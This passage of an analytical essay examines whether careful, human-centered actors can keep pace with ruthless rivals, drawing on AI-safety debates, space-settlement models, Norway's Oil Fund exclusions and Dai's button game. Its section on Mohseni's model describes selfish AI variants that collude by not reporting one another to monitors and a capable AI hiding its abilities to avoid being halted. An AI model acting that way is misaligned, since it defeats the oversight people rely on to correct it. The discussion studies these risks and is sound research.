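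Ryan Greenblatt answered that if alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power exactly as A's does and still defer to its humans about how to use the resources in the long run. B must also keep its humans alive, but that takes only a tiny fraction of its resources, so B has almost a 50 per cent chance of winning.

If alignment isn't solved, Greenblatt has B stop for a month to work on it, with a 50 per cent chance of success. Suppose B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead. B can afford the delay only if it is more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. It therefore wins with its humans still in charge in

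1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

of cases, compared with half if it didn't have to stop. That is a serious handicap, but B pays it only once.

The other participant expected safety checks to keep slowing B down. Even a perfectly aligned AI would need extensive checks before anyone could responsibly trust it, and teams willing to skip them would get ahead each time. If AIs make checking quick and easy, Greenblatt's estimate seems about right. If every new generation of AI needs another month of checks, B will eventually lose almost any lead it starts with. The replies to Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that some humans will still own the profits if AIs obey, but they don't establish that the careful owners will be among them.

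### Owners who care less about the long run

Some owners might give up control knowingly. One of the paper's authors suggested that people might accept a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, then lets their AI take over everything they own and do as it pleases. People who refused might then find it harder to keep up with those who accepted.

Less dramatically, people may just save less than their rival. In Christiano's example, humans spend only a tenth of their 99 per cent of resources on the long run, which gives the rival about 9 per cent of long-run influence instead of 1 per cent.

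He expects this loss to happen only once because he treats the part of each person that cares about the long run as a separate investor, who starts with less money but then does as well as anyone. The approximation fails if people keep withdrawing money from the investment. Suppose everyone earns 5 per cent a year on their holdings, and humans spend nine tenths of their earnings while the rival reinvests everything. Human holdings then grow by 0.5 per cent a year and the rival's by 5 per cent, so the rival catches up in about a century.

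Dai noted that the loss may recur if people's values are inconsistent over time. Someone who always intends to start saving next year never becomes the investor Christiano describes. An obedient AI could hold them to a savings plan, but only if it gave their earlier wishes priority over their current ones. This again raises the problem of when an AI may overrule its owner.

Dai also called the argument too glib because even a one-time loss could be enormous. On reflection, people might wish they had cared much more about the long run. In that case, much of what their AI helped them spend on the present would have been a mistake.

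Christiano shared some of this concern. He was particularly worried that people would give resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, which would be worse than failing to save them. If humans in his example gave such an AI a tenth of their resources and spent another tenth on their own long-run aims, the AI would have 10.9 per cent of all resources, compared with the 9.9 per cent spent on those aims, and would end up with slightly more than half of the long-run influence.

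A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* extended the one-time argument to people who refuse to listen to AI advice. Those people would lose influence, but people who listened would keep theirs and might help the others to listen. The commenter conceded that if only 1 per cent of people listened properly, human control over the future might fall a hundredfold. With Christiano's starting figures, the listeners would hold 0.99 per cent of the world's resources, about the same as the rival.

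Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubts that good advice makes up for an owner's lack of wisdom. Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have told him that price controls would be bad for Venezuela, but he either didn't ask or didn't listen. Byrnes sees no reason to expect a different result if the advisers had been AIs.

It may also not be enough for only some people to listen to their AIs. If half of the decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty to stop a race to weaken oversight of AI, and the other half think the treaty is stupid, the race will continue. The half that listened will then have to join the race or fall behind.

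## A civilization that wants happy lives against one that wants only to expand

In 2012 Carl Shulman imagined a contest in which the human-centered side plans well, saves everything and fully controls its machines. Two advanced civilizations start to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time, from neighboring stars. The Eudaimonians, named after the Greek word for flourishing, want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as they can. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts.

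### Expanding now and living well later

His main reason is that the Eudaimonians can postpone creating happy lives. They can send out self-copying probes much like the Locusts' until the probes have reached the most distant galaxies they can, and only then start building homes for people.

The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry different long-term instructions, but these would add almost no mass. A probe that can navigate between galaxies and build factories already needs an AI, star maps and a huge technical library. An instruction to create happy lives eventually, or to obey orders that arrive later, might increase this data by a billionth, and most of the probe's mass is in its engines, fuel and shielding anyway. Shulman guesses that the extra load might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. At that rate, after 10 billion light-years the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of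 a light-year behind, or about four days, which is less than the difference a stray meteorite could make.

The universe is expanding, and the most distant galaxies are receding too fast for any probe to catch, so the race ends long before a handicap of one part in a trillion matters. In an endless race, even this handicap would let the faster probes eventually surround the slower ones and take everything beyond them.

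Copying errors could in principle turn Eudaimonian probes into Locusts, the way mutations change living things. Shulman thinks this is unlikely because a computer can compare spare copies of its software and correct the mistakes.

He grants that the Eudaimonians too would dismantle solar systems for fuel if that got probes to distant galaxies sooner, because each system they burned early would win them many others. As the universe filled up, burning would gain them less, and they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they settled.

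The economist Robin Hanson commented on Shulman's post that this could work if the patient side controlled a large part of the frontier from the start, and that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

### Why settlers might burn what they reach

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race of this kind. It assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled stars, so whoever lands first gets them. In the model, colonies act independently, their values vary, and settlement has gone on long enough for the fastest settlers to dominate its leading edge.

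Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" toward other stars. Let R be the resources the colony has built up, C the cost of a seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. The number of surviving seeds per colony is then

G = R / (C × A)

If G were greater than one, the leading settlers could trade the surplus for speed by leaving earlier or flying farther, and their descendants would pull ahead. G is therefore exactly one at a stable leading edge. Each colony there puts all its growth into launching seeds, and on average only one of its seeds founds another colony.

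Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Settlers in a hurry use whatever they can quickly turn into more seeds. They may ignore most of a star's light, because collecting it takes too long.

A slower civilization could live on what the first wave of colonists leaves behind. Hanson notes that a second wave from the same starting point, moving at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would cover about half as much volume. Eudaimonians who refused to race might therefore still get a good deal of territory, though without its richest resources.

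Shulman's settlers can stop burning resources because they still want what their founders wanted. In Hanson's account, the settlers at the leading edge after many generations are those who value whatever keeps them at the front, so they can't stop.

### A rival who doesn't mind the waste

An agreement to limit waste, like the one Carlsmith hopes for in arms races, appeals only to rivals who mind the waste. In a 2025 talk, he imagined settlers who could burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. A paperclip maker would hate this as much as a Eudaimonian would, since both want to use the galaxy for something. A locust, which wants only to expand, would burn the galaxy and has no reason to join the agreement.

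Wei Dai's small model of a race between settlers can show what such a rival costs. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by using up some of what they own. If one spends a and the other spends b, the first ends with

(0.5 − a) + a / (a + b)

The first part is what the player keeps, and the second is the share of the new galaxy they win. A player gains by spending more as long as b / (a + b)² is above 1. If both players spend up to that point, each spends 0.25, wins half of the new galaxy and ends with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed not to race, each could have ended with a whole galaxy.

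Dai didn't include a locust, so the locust figures below are a new calculation using the same formula. The locust spends its entire 0.5, and the other player's best reply is to spend about 0.21.

| Situation | Player spends | Share of second galaxy | Player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree not to race | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Both race, and both want to keep what they own | 0.25 | 50% | 0.75 |
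| Rival is a locust; player gives the best reply | 0.21 | 29% | 0.59 |
| Rival is a locust; player matches it in full | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |

A player can match the locust by copying it, but does better by giving way. Copying leaves both with 0.50, while giving way leaves the player with 0.59 and the locust with 0.71. The strategy-stealing assumption holds here in the sense that the player can keep up, though keeping up isn't what the player wants most.

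Some locusts might still accept a deal. Suppose a locust cares only about its share of the second galaxy, not about whether anything burns. It can expect 71 per cent from a race, so it should accept 80 per cent without one. The other player would then keep 0.5, gain 0.2 and end with 0.7, which is better than 0.59 but much worse than the whole galaxy that an ordinary rival would have agreed to. Carlsmith describes this milder kind of locust in ForeCast's podcast interview *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, where the problem is that locusts weaken everyone else's bargaining position. A locust that enjoys burning for its own sake would refuse even 80 per cent.

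### One long jump or many short ones

Dai's players burn part of one galaxy to compete for one more. If two or more galaxies were at stake, the same formula would make it best to match the locust's spending in full. With four at stake, each side would spend all of its half galaxy and win two.

Suppose the same four galaxies come up one at a time, and the locust burns everything it has in each race. The other player ends with about 0.62 of a galaxy if it gives the best reply each time, or 0.5 if it always matches the locust. So how much the other player loses by copying the locust depends mostly on whether settlers can reach the universe in one or two jumps or must burn each galaxy to get to the next.

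*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilization could spread to other galaxies. Machines would take the planet Mercury apart over about 31 years and build a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. Launchers powered by the swarm would then fire probes directly at every galaxy within range. Each probe would carry a 30-gram self-copying machine and a rocket for slowing down. The machine is very light for something that has to rebuild an industry, but an acorn weighing a gram can grow into an oak.

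| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Sun's output needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tons instead of 30 grams, the fusion version would need 11,400 years of sunlight, which is very little compared with the billions of years the sun has left. After arriving in a galaxy, the machines would build another swarm and settle that galaxy's stars in the same way. Only about two steps would separate the original civilization from most of its colonies. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that there would be too few generations for Hanson's selection to take effect, so settlers would not tend to waste resources.

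They consider dust and rocket efficiency their weakest assumptions. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a speck of dust can destroy a probe, so they assume 40 are sent to each galaxy. If large dust particles were ten times as common as they assume, probes would have trouble getting beyond the small group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

These figures are consistent with Greenblatt's view that burning more energy gains little. Dai replied with an argument written by a language model that the energy a probe needs rises without limit as it approaches the speed of light, so anyone who wanted to arrive first would have to burn vastly more. Another participant answered that going from 99.9 per cent of light speed to 99.99 and beyond eventually gives no meaningful advantage.

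Extra speed can matter a lot if the first to arrive gets the galaxy. Over a billion light-years, a probe traveling at 99.9 per cent of light speed arrives some nine million years before one at 99 per cent. The faster probe needs only about 3.5 times the launch energy per kilogram, plus more fuel for slowing down. Even if this multiplied the total energy needed for the antimatter version by a hundred, it would come to about ten days of sunlight, which both sides could easily supply.

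*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) looks more closely at two groups racing from the same place. If they know each other's plans, the richer group wins every target, because it can send equally heavy probes to the same places slightly faster. A small lead in resources would matter far more than in Dai's model, whichever side had it. The advantage disappears once both sides reach the highest speed their probes can survive. At about 99.7 per cent of light speed, interstellar gas would heat a solid cube a meter across to the melting point of iron, although a thinner probe could go faster.

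Over a billion light-years, a probe can make up for a year's delay by flying about a billionth faster. Eudaimonians who stopped for a thousand years to think about their values could therefore still catch up, unless the locusts' probes were already traveling at the maximum possible speed.

Dai's better reply was that the sides could send more probes instead of faster ones. Sandberg agrees that this might make sense at the speed limit. Each extra probe then adds another chance of arriving first, and a side can use any amount of resources on probes. If arrival times are random, a side's chance of being first equals its share of the probes, which is the formula in Dai's model.

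The lottery wastes little if the sides do most of their spending at the start. Two civilizations could then spend everything they own on a race for four billion galaxies and lose only a tiny fraction of what they stand to win. The waste would be large only if they kept using up galaxies during the race.

Dai suggested how that could happen. Direct flights might become impractical beyond about ten times the usual distance between neighboring galaxies. If settlers could also turn a star's mass into energy quickly, perhaps by using small black holes, colonies in the middle would always have new targets within range. With the density of galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg use, crossing the reachable universe would then take a hundred jumps or more, which would leave plenty of time for the selection Hanson describes.

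Probes also have good reason to stop on the way, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched at half the speed of light gets 86 per cent farther if it stops every billion years to launch again. Each stop needs only enough energy to relaunch one probe, or a few in case some fail. Sandberg concludes that the energy spent on speed would be very small compared with the space reached, and doesn't expect large-scale settlement to waste significant resources.

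On these estimates, Shulman and Greenblatt have the better case. But their case depends on machines surviving flights of billions of years, and estimates of how much large dust they would hit vary widely.

### Keeping a galaxy after settling it

Under Shulman's plan, the Eudaimonians are vulnerable when they stop expanding and start using their galaxies for happy lives. If the locusts can then take those galaxies by force, winning the race to claim them was pointless.

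Sandberg assumes that a civilization can't gain resources by invading another, because a defender able to convert matter into energy could destroy everything of value before losing it. The invader would then have used more resources than it gained. This threat is more believable from a civilization that wants only to expand than from one whose galaxies are full of people it cares about.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought defenders were about 80 per cent likely to have the advantage. Things in space are far apart, and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources, so whoever reaches a place first may need only a small part of its resources to defend it. On this view, doing nothing about locusts, the civilizations that want only to expand, would lose roughly 20 per cent of the future's expected value. However, the most efficient giant structures may be easy targets because they can't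 dodge fast enough, and attackers might also be able to make stars explode.

Carlsmith is struck by how confidently people tell him that defense would win in space. If it doesn't, the Eudaimonians will need a large arsenal, and they won't be able to negotiate limits on weapons with a rival that loves building them.

### Stopping locusts before they start

How much this matters depends on how often locusts arise. Shulman doubted that anyone would get excited about building probes that only copy themselves when the same effort could produce something people want. Carlsmith admits that he picked the locust from all possible values because its strategy is the hardest to copy, and he takes some comfort from this, since real competition might never produce such a rival. But he also thinks competition pushes toward such rivals, because those who come to value growth for its own sake may grow faster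 than those who see it as a means to something else.

His remedy is to prevent locusts from arising or from growing strong enough to win. A civilization could forbid anyone to create agents with such values. It could also limit space settlement, reproduction, technical progress or military power.

Such rules would have to be in place before the first launch. In a 1998 email exchange, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Dai suggested that other colonists in the same area could enforce property rights. Hanson replied that settlers without property rights already move at the fastest speed they can sustain, so the resources needed to catch anyone who gets ahead grow roughly exponentially with the size of their lead. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behavior during a crucial era.

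Sandberg reaches a similar conclusion, though he expects little waste from the race itself. Once settlers are too far apart to enforce agreements, bad rules or a lack of rules could still cause enormous losses. Most of the value of the universe's resources may come from using them in the very distant future, and using them too early could reduce what they achieve by a factor of 10^30.

Carlsmith finds his own remedy frightening. He compares it to Cronus eating his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. People who call for more control tend to picture their favorite version, and may instead get totalitarian rule, or a stagnant and incompetent monopoly that keeps everyone else out. The controls might also lock in today's values, which Carlsmith would regret because he thinks our morality is incoherent and immature.

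Carlsmith is also unsure that controls on competition would work. Firms, ideas and the parts of a single organization all compete, and it is unclear how much of this competition a government would have to suppress. A civilization that did suppress it might then meet one from elsewhere that wants only to expand, and lose. Carlsmith guesses that life is too rare for us to have such neighbors, but he isn't confident.

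Fin, the podcast's host, proposed a less drastic arrangement, in which everyone except the locusts makes a deal and works together to restrain any locust that appears. Carlsmith thought this plausible but was uneasy about it. He had come to regret the word "locust", which makes a range of agents sound like pests, and he wanted any grand bargain to include as many of them as possible. His worry is reasonable because many possible rivals would value growth only somewhat more than others do, and a coalition that treated them all as enemies would miss deals that the milder ones would accept.

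Despite these dangers, Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where locusts are concerned.

### How bad a fully competitive world would be

The case for taking such risks is weaker if a fully competitive world would be tolerable. Carlsmith doesn't expect such a world to be mindless. Unlike real locusts, which strip a field and starve, a civilization competing for galaxies has to build excellent spaceships and understand the universe very well. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, such a world would contain a lot of consciousness. He is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, but usefulness gives the strong little reason to be kind to the weak. He thinks a terrible result is plausible enough that nobody should simply let competition run.

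Beren Millidge was more optimistic in a December 2025 talk at a workshop on life after advanced AI. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. One reason is that when a species becomes very common, others gain by evolving to exploit its weaknesses. Another is that energy used for one ability isn't available for others, so species specialize.

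Millidge thinks human values came from the same kind of competition. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, so evolution favored affection and anger at people who cheat. Competing AIs might develop something similar if they had roughly equal power, opportunities to benefit from trade, good communication, and repeated dealings with others who remember how they behaved. They would also have to lack the computing power to work out exactly when cheating would benefit them, since otherwise they wouldn't need general rules like "don't steal".

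Commenters objected that cooperating with someone because it is useful isn't the same as caring about them, since a person who cooperates only for their own benefit will betray an ally once the benefit ends. AIs might also build trust and reputations among themselves but exclude humans, much as corporations make agreements with each other without anyone valuing corporations for their own sake. One commenter argued that no natural force, including competition, reliably produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed, replying that competition can produce good things but doesn't always, and that the cooperation it produces needn't involve humans. Another commenter then suggested that competition had produced goodness only among humans of similar power, and found humans' treatment of other animals less encouraging.

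Carlsmith has a parable about the idea that we should trust competition because it made us. A process turns small fish into middle-sized fish, and will go on to produce big fish that eat the middle-sized ones. A middle-sized fish can be glad the process got this far and still want it to stop.

The leading edge of a race through space would meet few of Millidge's conditions. Settlers moving at nearly the speed of light would seldom deal with the same neighbor twice, and they could wait millions of years for a reply to a message. Millidge says that a probe sent to a galaxy billions of light-years away would exchange only a few thoughts with the mind that sent it, and might come to want different things. That possibility also weakens Shulman's argument that error correction would keep the Eudaimonians' values intact. Comparing copies can protect the instructions a probe set out with, but it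 can't guarantee that a mind that keeps learning for billions of years will still interpret them as its makers did.

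## An investor who refuses some profits

It is easier to measure what an investor loses by acting on its scruples than what a civilization racing through space would lose. The Government Pension Fund Global, which most Norwegians call the Oil Fund, invests Norway's oil and gas income abroad. It is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026 according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Its managers must earn the highest return they can at an acceptable risk, but they must also exclude some companies on ethical grounds. They publish an estimate of what the exclusions cost.

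### A gap of 0.03 points a year

The fund excludes some companies for what they make, such as nuclear weapons or tobacco, and others for how they behave, such as causing severe environmental damage. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025* compares the fund's benchmark share index with the same index before any exclusions.

| Reason for exclusion | Effect on total return since 2006 (percentage points) | Effect per year (percentage points) |
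|---|---|---|
| Product | −3.51 | −0.04 |
| Conduct | +1.10 | +0.01 |
| Both together | −2.42 | −0.03 |

Someone who put $100 into the index in 2006 would have ended 2025 with $2.42 less because of the exclusions. Most of the loss came from excluding weapons makers, and some from excluding tobacco. Excluding companies for their conduct made money, especially when the reason was environmental damage.

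The managers also sell shares for purely financial reasons when they think a company's treatment of people or nature will eventually hurt its value. These sales have added about 0.01 points a year since 2012, but they cost 0.04 points in 2025. Since one year's effect can be larger than the 0.03 points a year that the ethical exclusions have cost on average, that average is only a rough guide to the future.

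Suppose a second fund invests without ethical limits and grows 0.03 percentage points a year faster. If the two funds started equal, the second would hold 50.7 per cent of their combined wealth after a century and 57 per cent after a thousand years. If it started with 1 per cent, it would need about 15,000 years to catch up. For the Norwegian fund, 0.03 per cent is 6.6 billion kroner a year, though the true cost is lower because the fund also holds bonds and property. By comparison, NRK reported that the fund's value fell by 670 billion kroner in the third quarter of 2026.

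Spending slows a fund's growth much more than ethical exclusions do. Tollersrud writes in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (2026) that the Norwegian welfare state has come to depend completely on the fund's returns. A government that withdrew 3 per cent of such a fund every year would slow its growth a hundred times as much as the exclusions do. A rival that started with 1 per cent of the fund's assets and withdrew nothing would catch up in about 150 years.

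### When refusing gets expensive

The exclusions cost little because they cover a small part of the market. If the excluded companies make up a fraction w of the market and earn e points a year more than the rest, an investor who leaves them out gives up

w × e

points a year. Leaving out 2 per cent of the market costs 0.03 points if those companies earn 1.5 points more than the others. Leaving out a fifth of the market, when that fifth earns 5 points more, costs a full point a year. The rival that needed 15,000 years would then need only 460.

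Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, worried about the larger kind of loss. The fund had excluded Caterpillar, an American construction equipment maker whose machines the Israeli military used. Tollersrud reports that Stoltenberg saw an imminent danger that the fund would have to sell its shares in a large American technology company on the same grounds, which would weaken its returns. In November 2025 the government suspended all new ethical exclusions and appointed a committee to review the rules.

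The measured cost is therefore low partly because Norway stopped adding exclusions when they threatened to become expensive. Martin Sandbu, a *Financial Times* commentator, thought it would hurt Norway's reputation that a country richer than ever could no longer afford its ethics. The episode is also discouraging for a human-centered owner because no competitor was forcing Norway to stop.

### Whether sin stocks earn more

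Investors call the shares of alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies "sin stocks". Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in 2009 that American sin stocks earned more than comparable shares between 1980 and 2006. Alpha Architect (2016) puts the difference at 0.26 percentage points a month, or about 3 a year, after adjusting for market movements, company size, cheapness and recent price trends. Institutions such as pension funds also owned 23 per cent less of these companies than of similar ones.

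Hong and Kacperczyk's explanation was that social norms keep many investors away. Fewer buyers mean a lower price, so those who do buy get the same profits for less money.

Later researchers accepted the higher returns but disputed the cause. In *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017), as summarized by the investment firm Mirova, David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi found that sin companies' high profitability and cautious investment fully explained these returns. Sin companies tend to have both traits, and companies that do earn higher returns whatever they sell. Richey got a similar result, which Swedroe describes in *Sin Stocks Are Profitable*. Vice stocks beat the returns predicted by older models by 2.5 to 2.9 per cent a year, but this advantage fell to 0.1 per cent once Richey included profitability and investment.

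Luo and Balvers, in *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk*, defend an explanation closer to the original one. They argue that investors demand extra return for the risk that a boycott will spread, which raises returns even at some companies that nobody is boycotting. The premium varies with the share of the market's wealth held by socially responsible investors.

If Blitz and Fabozzi are right, a scrupulous investor can get the same return by buying other profitable companies that invest cautiously. This is strategy-stealing in Christiano's sense, because the investor finds an equally good plan without owning tobacco companies. If the boycott explanation is right, scrupulous investors raise their rival's returns by keeping sin stocks cheap. But the rival's advantage should shrink as it grows, because its own purchases push prices up and scrupulous investors have less money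 with which to hold them down. On either account, projecting a lead of 3 percentage points a year over centuries would be a mistake. Even at the full premium, an investor who left out 2 per cent of the market would lose only about 0.06 percentage points a year.

### What shelters the Norwegian fund

The fund loses little money by refusing some investments because it has so many others. It owns shares in more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). Courts protect what it owns, and no rival fund is trying to destroy it. But a company that won't lie to its customers, or an army that won't use a certain weapon, may have no alternative that works as well.

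Tollersrud notes that Norway itself is buying frigates from BAE Systems, a British company whose shares the fund can't hold because BAE is involved in making nuclear weapons. Stoltenberg called it a paradox that NATO relies on nuclear weapons for deterrence while the fund can't invest in the companies that make this deterrence credible. In October 2026 the review committee proposed an exception for companies from allied nuclear-weapon states that have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Raymond Johansen, the head of Norwegian People's Aid, replied that anyone who sees nuclear weapons as an investment opportunity has not understood the risk they pose.

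The 0.03 points are therefore the cost of not owning arms companies when other people's arms protect the investor's country. They don't measure what the country would lose without those arms.

### How generous AIs lose to selfish ones

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, by Aydin Mohseni, describes a much harsher contest among variants, which are copies and modified versions of AI systems. Variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Generous variants leave a share x of their resources to people, and selfish variants leave nothing. Monitors catch a selfish variant with probability q and take a fraction s of its resources.

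A generous variant keeps 1 − x. A selfish variant keeps 1 − sq on average, so it grows faster whenever

sq < x

Suppose that generous variants leave 5 per cent to people, and that monitors catch 20 per cent of the selfish variants and remove half of what they hold. Selfish variants then keep 90 per cent on average, while generous ones keep 95 per cent, so the selfish variants die out.

The result changes if the monitors come from the same population, because selfish variants don't report each other. As these variants spread, fewer monitors report them.

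| Selfish share of the population | Chance of getting caught | Selfish variants keep | Generous variants keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 20% | 90% | 95% |
| 25% | 15% | 92.5% | 95% |
| 50% | 10% | 95% | 95% |
| 75% | 5% | 97.5% | 95% |

Once selfish variants make up more than half of the population, they take over. In general, the tipping point is 1 − x/(sq), where q is the chance of getting caught while selfish variants are still rare. The more the generous variants give away, the easier they are to displace. If they left 8 per cent to people instead of 5, the tipping point would fall to 20 per cent, and if they left 1 per cent, it would rise to 90 per cent.

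Without monitors, the speed of the takeover depends on how fast the variants grow. If a selfish variant that keeps everything grows at 100 per cent a year, a generous one that leaves 5 per cent grows at 95 per cent. With continuous compounding, as in the earlier share calculations, selfish variants that start with 1 per cent of the resources would hold half of them after about 92 years, or about 920 years if both types grew a tenth as fast.

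Mohseni counts any loss to a selfish variant as a sanction, including developers retiring it or customers leaving it. But sanctions may weaken as AI improves. If people would halt a highly capable AI once they recognized its abilities, it has a reason to hide them whether or not it is aligned. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. This advice is sound but hard to follow if only other AIs can keep up with the ones being monitored.

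Generosity also has a free-rider problem. When several AIs care about people to different degrees, each would prefer that the others give. In Mohseni's equilibrium, an AI gives only after every AI that cares more has given away all it has. The most caring AIs therefore stop growing first, and those that care less end up with the resources.

Mohseni is mainly concerned with AIs that have their own aims. If AI remains a tool, he writes, the second party in the model is the people who control it, and the question becomes how much they care about everyone else. The selection result then applies to rival owners. An owner who gives away 5 per cent falls behind one who gives nothing, unless the selfish owner can expect to lose at least as much to taxes, fines or boycotts.

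### Giving later

The result assumes that resources given to people no longer contribute to growth, so it mostly doesn't apply to an owner who gives later, like Shulman's Eudaimonians. For such an owner, x in the formula is close to zero, and almost any sanction will keep selfish rivals out. If keeping people alive in the meantime takes a thousandth of the owner's resources, monitors who remove half of what a selfish variant holds need to catch only one in 500 such variants.

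Postponing the payout removes the disadvantage of giving, but it also removes most of the evidence of who intends to give. Until the payout begins, an AI that intends to give later behaves exactly like one that never will. Monitors can't just look for AIs that leave nothing to people, because the well-meaning ones leave almost nothing too. They would have to inspect the AIs' goals, which is much harder than counting what the AIs hand over.

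The promise must also be enforceable when it comes due. Mohseni argues that people should bind AI to future terms while they can still halt its development, because terms agreed later will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. The same applies to a human owner who promises the public a share in fifty years, since by then the public may have no way to collect it.

Finally, if growth never slows down, an owner who postpones giving until year 100 begins to fall behind in year 100. Postponing helps if the competition eventually ends, or if the owner is strong enough by year 100 to make the others give too.

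### Three kinds of costly value

Norway's exclusions and Mohseni's gifts to people are different kinds of cost, and only one of them can wait.

Consumption means using resources for people's lives, including food, medicine, homes and leisure. Most of it can be postponed, and reinvesting first may allow more of it later. But people can't postpone what they need to survive until then, and an owner who wants to benefit particular people must do so while they are alive. A fund that saves for two centuries may greatly benefit future Norwegians, but not those alive today. Consuming now causes a one-time loss of influence, as Christiano expects, if people then don't draw on their savings.

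Following a rule against actions such as lying can't be postponed, because a negotiator who lies now and plans to become honest after winning every contract is already breaking the rule. The loss from following it depends on how many opportunities it closes and how good the alternatives are, which is the w × e of the Norwegian exclusions. The loss may be close to zero, or even negative, since customers and partners often prefer to deal with people who don't lie. A law against fraud reduces it further by penalizing rivals who lie. But the loss can be ruinous if one lie decides the whole contest.

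The remaining problem is that the winning method may itself do harm. Suppose the most profitable way to run a factory poisons a river, and the owner wants the profits to help the town downstream. Copying the rival's method would harm the town, but refusing may not help it either if the rival then builds the factory. Many ethical investors face this problem, because selling a share only transfers it to someone else. An owner who objects to doing the poisoning can refuse, but one who cares about the town needs a rule that stops the rival too. AI companies that make safety commitments face the same problem when a rival makes none.

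An owner can put off dealing with harm of this kind only if money can repair it. Suppose the poisonous method earns an extra 10 million dollars, which grows at 5 per cent a year to 43 million after thirty years. If cleaning the river then costs 30 million, the owner could copy the rival, clean the river and still be 13 million ahead. This calculation leaves out any deaths from drinking the water during those thirty years, which money cannot repair.

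## A race in which one side will risk everyone's destruction

If the fastest way to win might destroy both sides, an owner who wants people to survive has a reason not to copy it, since money can't repair a disaster that kills everyone. A rival who cares only about winning may have no such reason. Wei Dai's button game gives a numerical example of this handicap, in which the more cautious player gives up at the start.

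### The button game

Two players, A and B, compete for a prize that at most one of them can win. A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. If A presses, there is a 60 per cent chance that A wins and a 40 per cent chance that both lose. If A surrenders, B wins. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and pressing now gives B the 60 per cent chance of winning. If B passes too, each has an even chance of winning.

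| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A would rather win, but thinks B's victory is far better than ruin. For B, losing to A is as bad as ruin.

If B gets a turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B presses. A can predict this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing first is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A surrenders, and B wins without pressing the button or making a threat.

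The button works equally well for both sides, so B's advantage doesn't come from skill. Suppose B also valued A's victory at 2. Passing would then be worth 2.5 to B, more than the 1.8 from pressing, so B would pass. A would pass too, and each would win half the time.

B needn't care nearly that much. If B values A's victory at v, passing is worth 1.5 + 0.5v to B, which is more than 1.8 once v is above 0.6, a fifth of what B's own victory is worth to it. A could therefore get B to pass by making a binding promise to share the prize. If the promise made A's victory worth 0.7 to B and lowered its worth to A from 3 to 2.3, B would pass. A could then pass as well and expect 2.15, which is better than surrendering.

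If the button failed only one time in ten, pressing would be worth 2.7 to either player, and even two players with A's values would press it.

A can copy B. If A pressed first, A would win 60 per cent of the time and B would never win, so A can gain at least as much influence as B. But copying B means accepting a 40 per cent chance of ruin, which matters more to A than to B because A has more to lose from ruin when B would otherwise have won.

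### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI, in which each team chooses how large a risk to take. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

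A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* toward the others. In the button game, B has an enmity of 1 and A has an enmity of 1/3. The number μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable, and whoever takes the most risk wins.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a team that is equally safe is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

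s = μ / (en)

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Adding teams reduces safety, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about the quality of its own AI.

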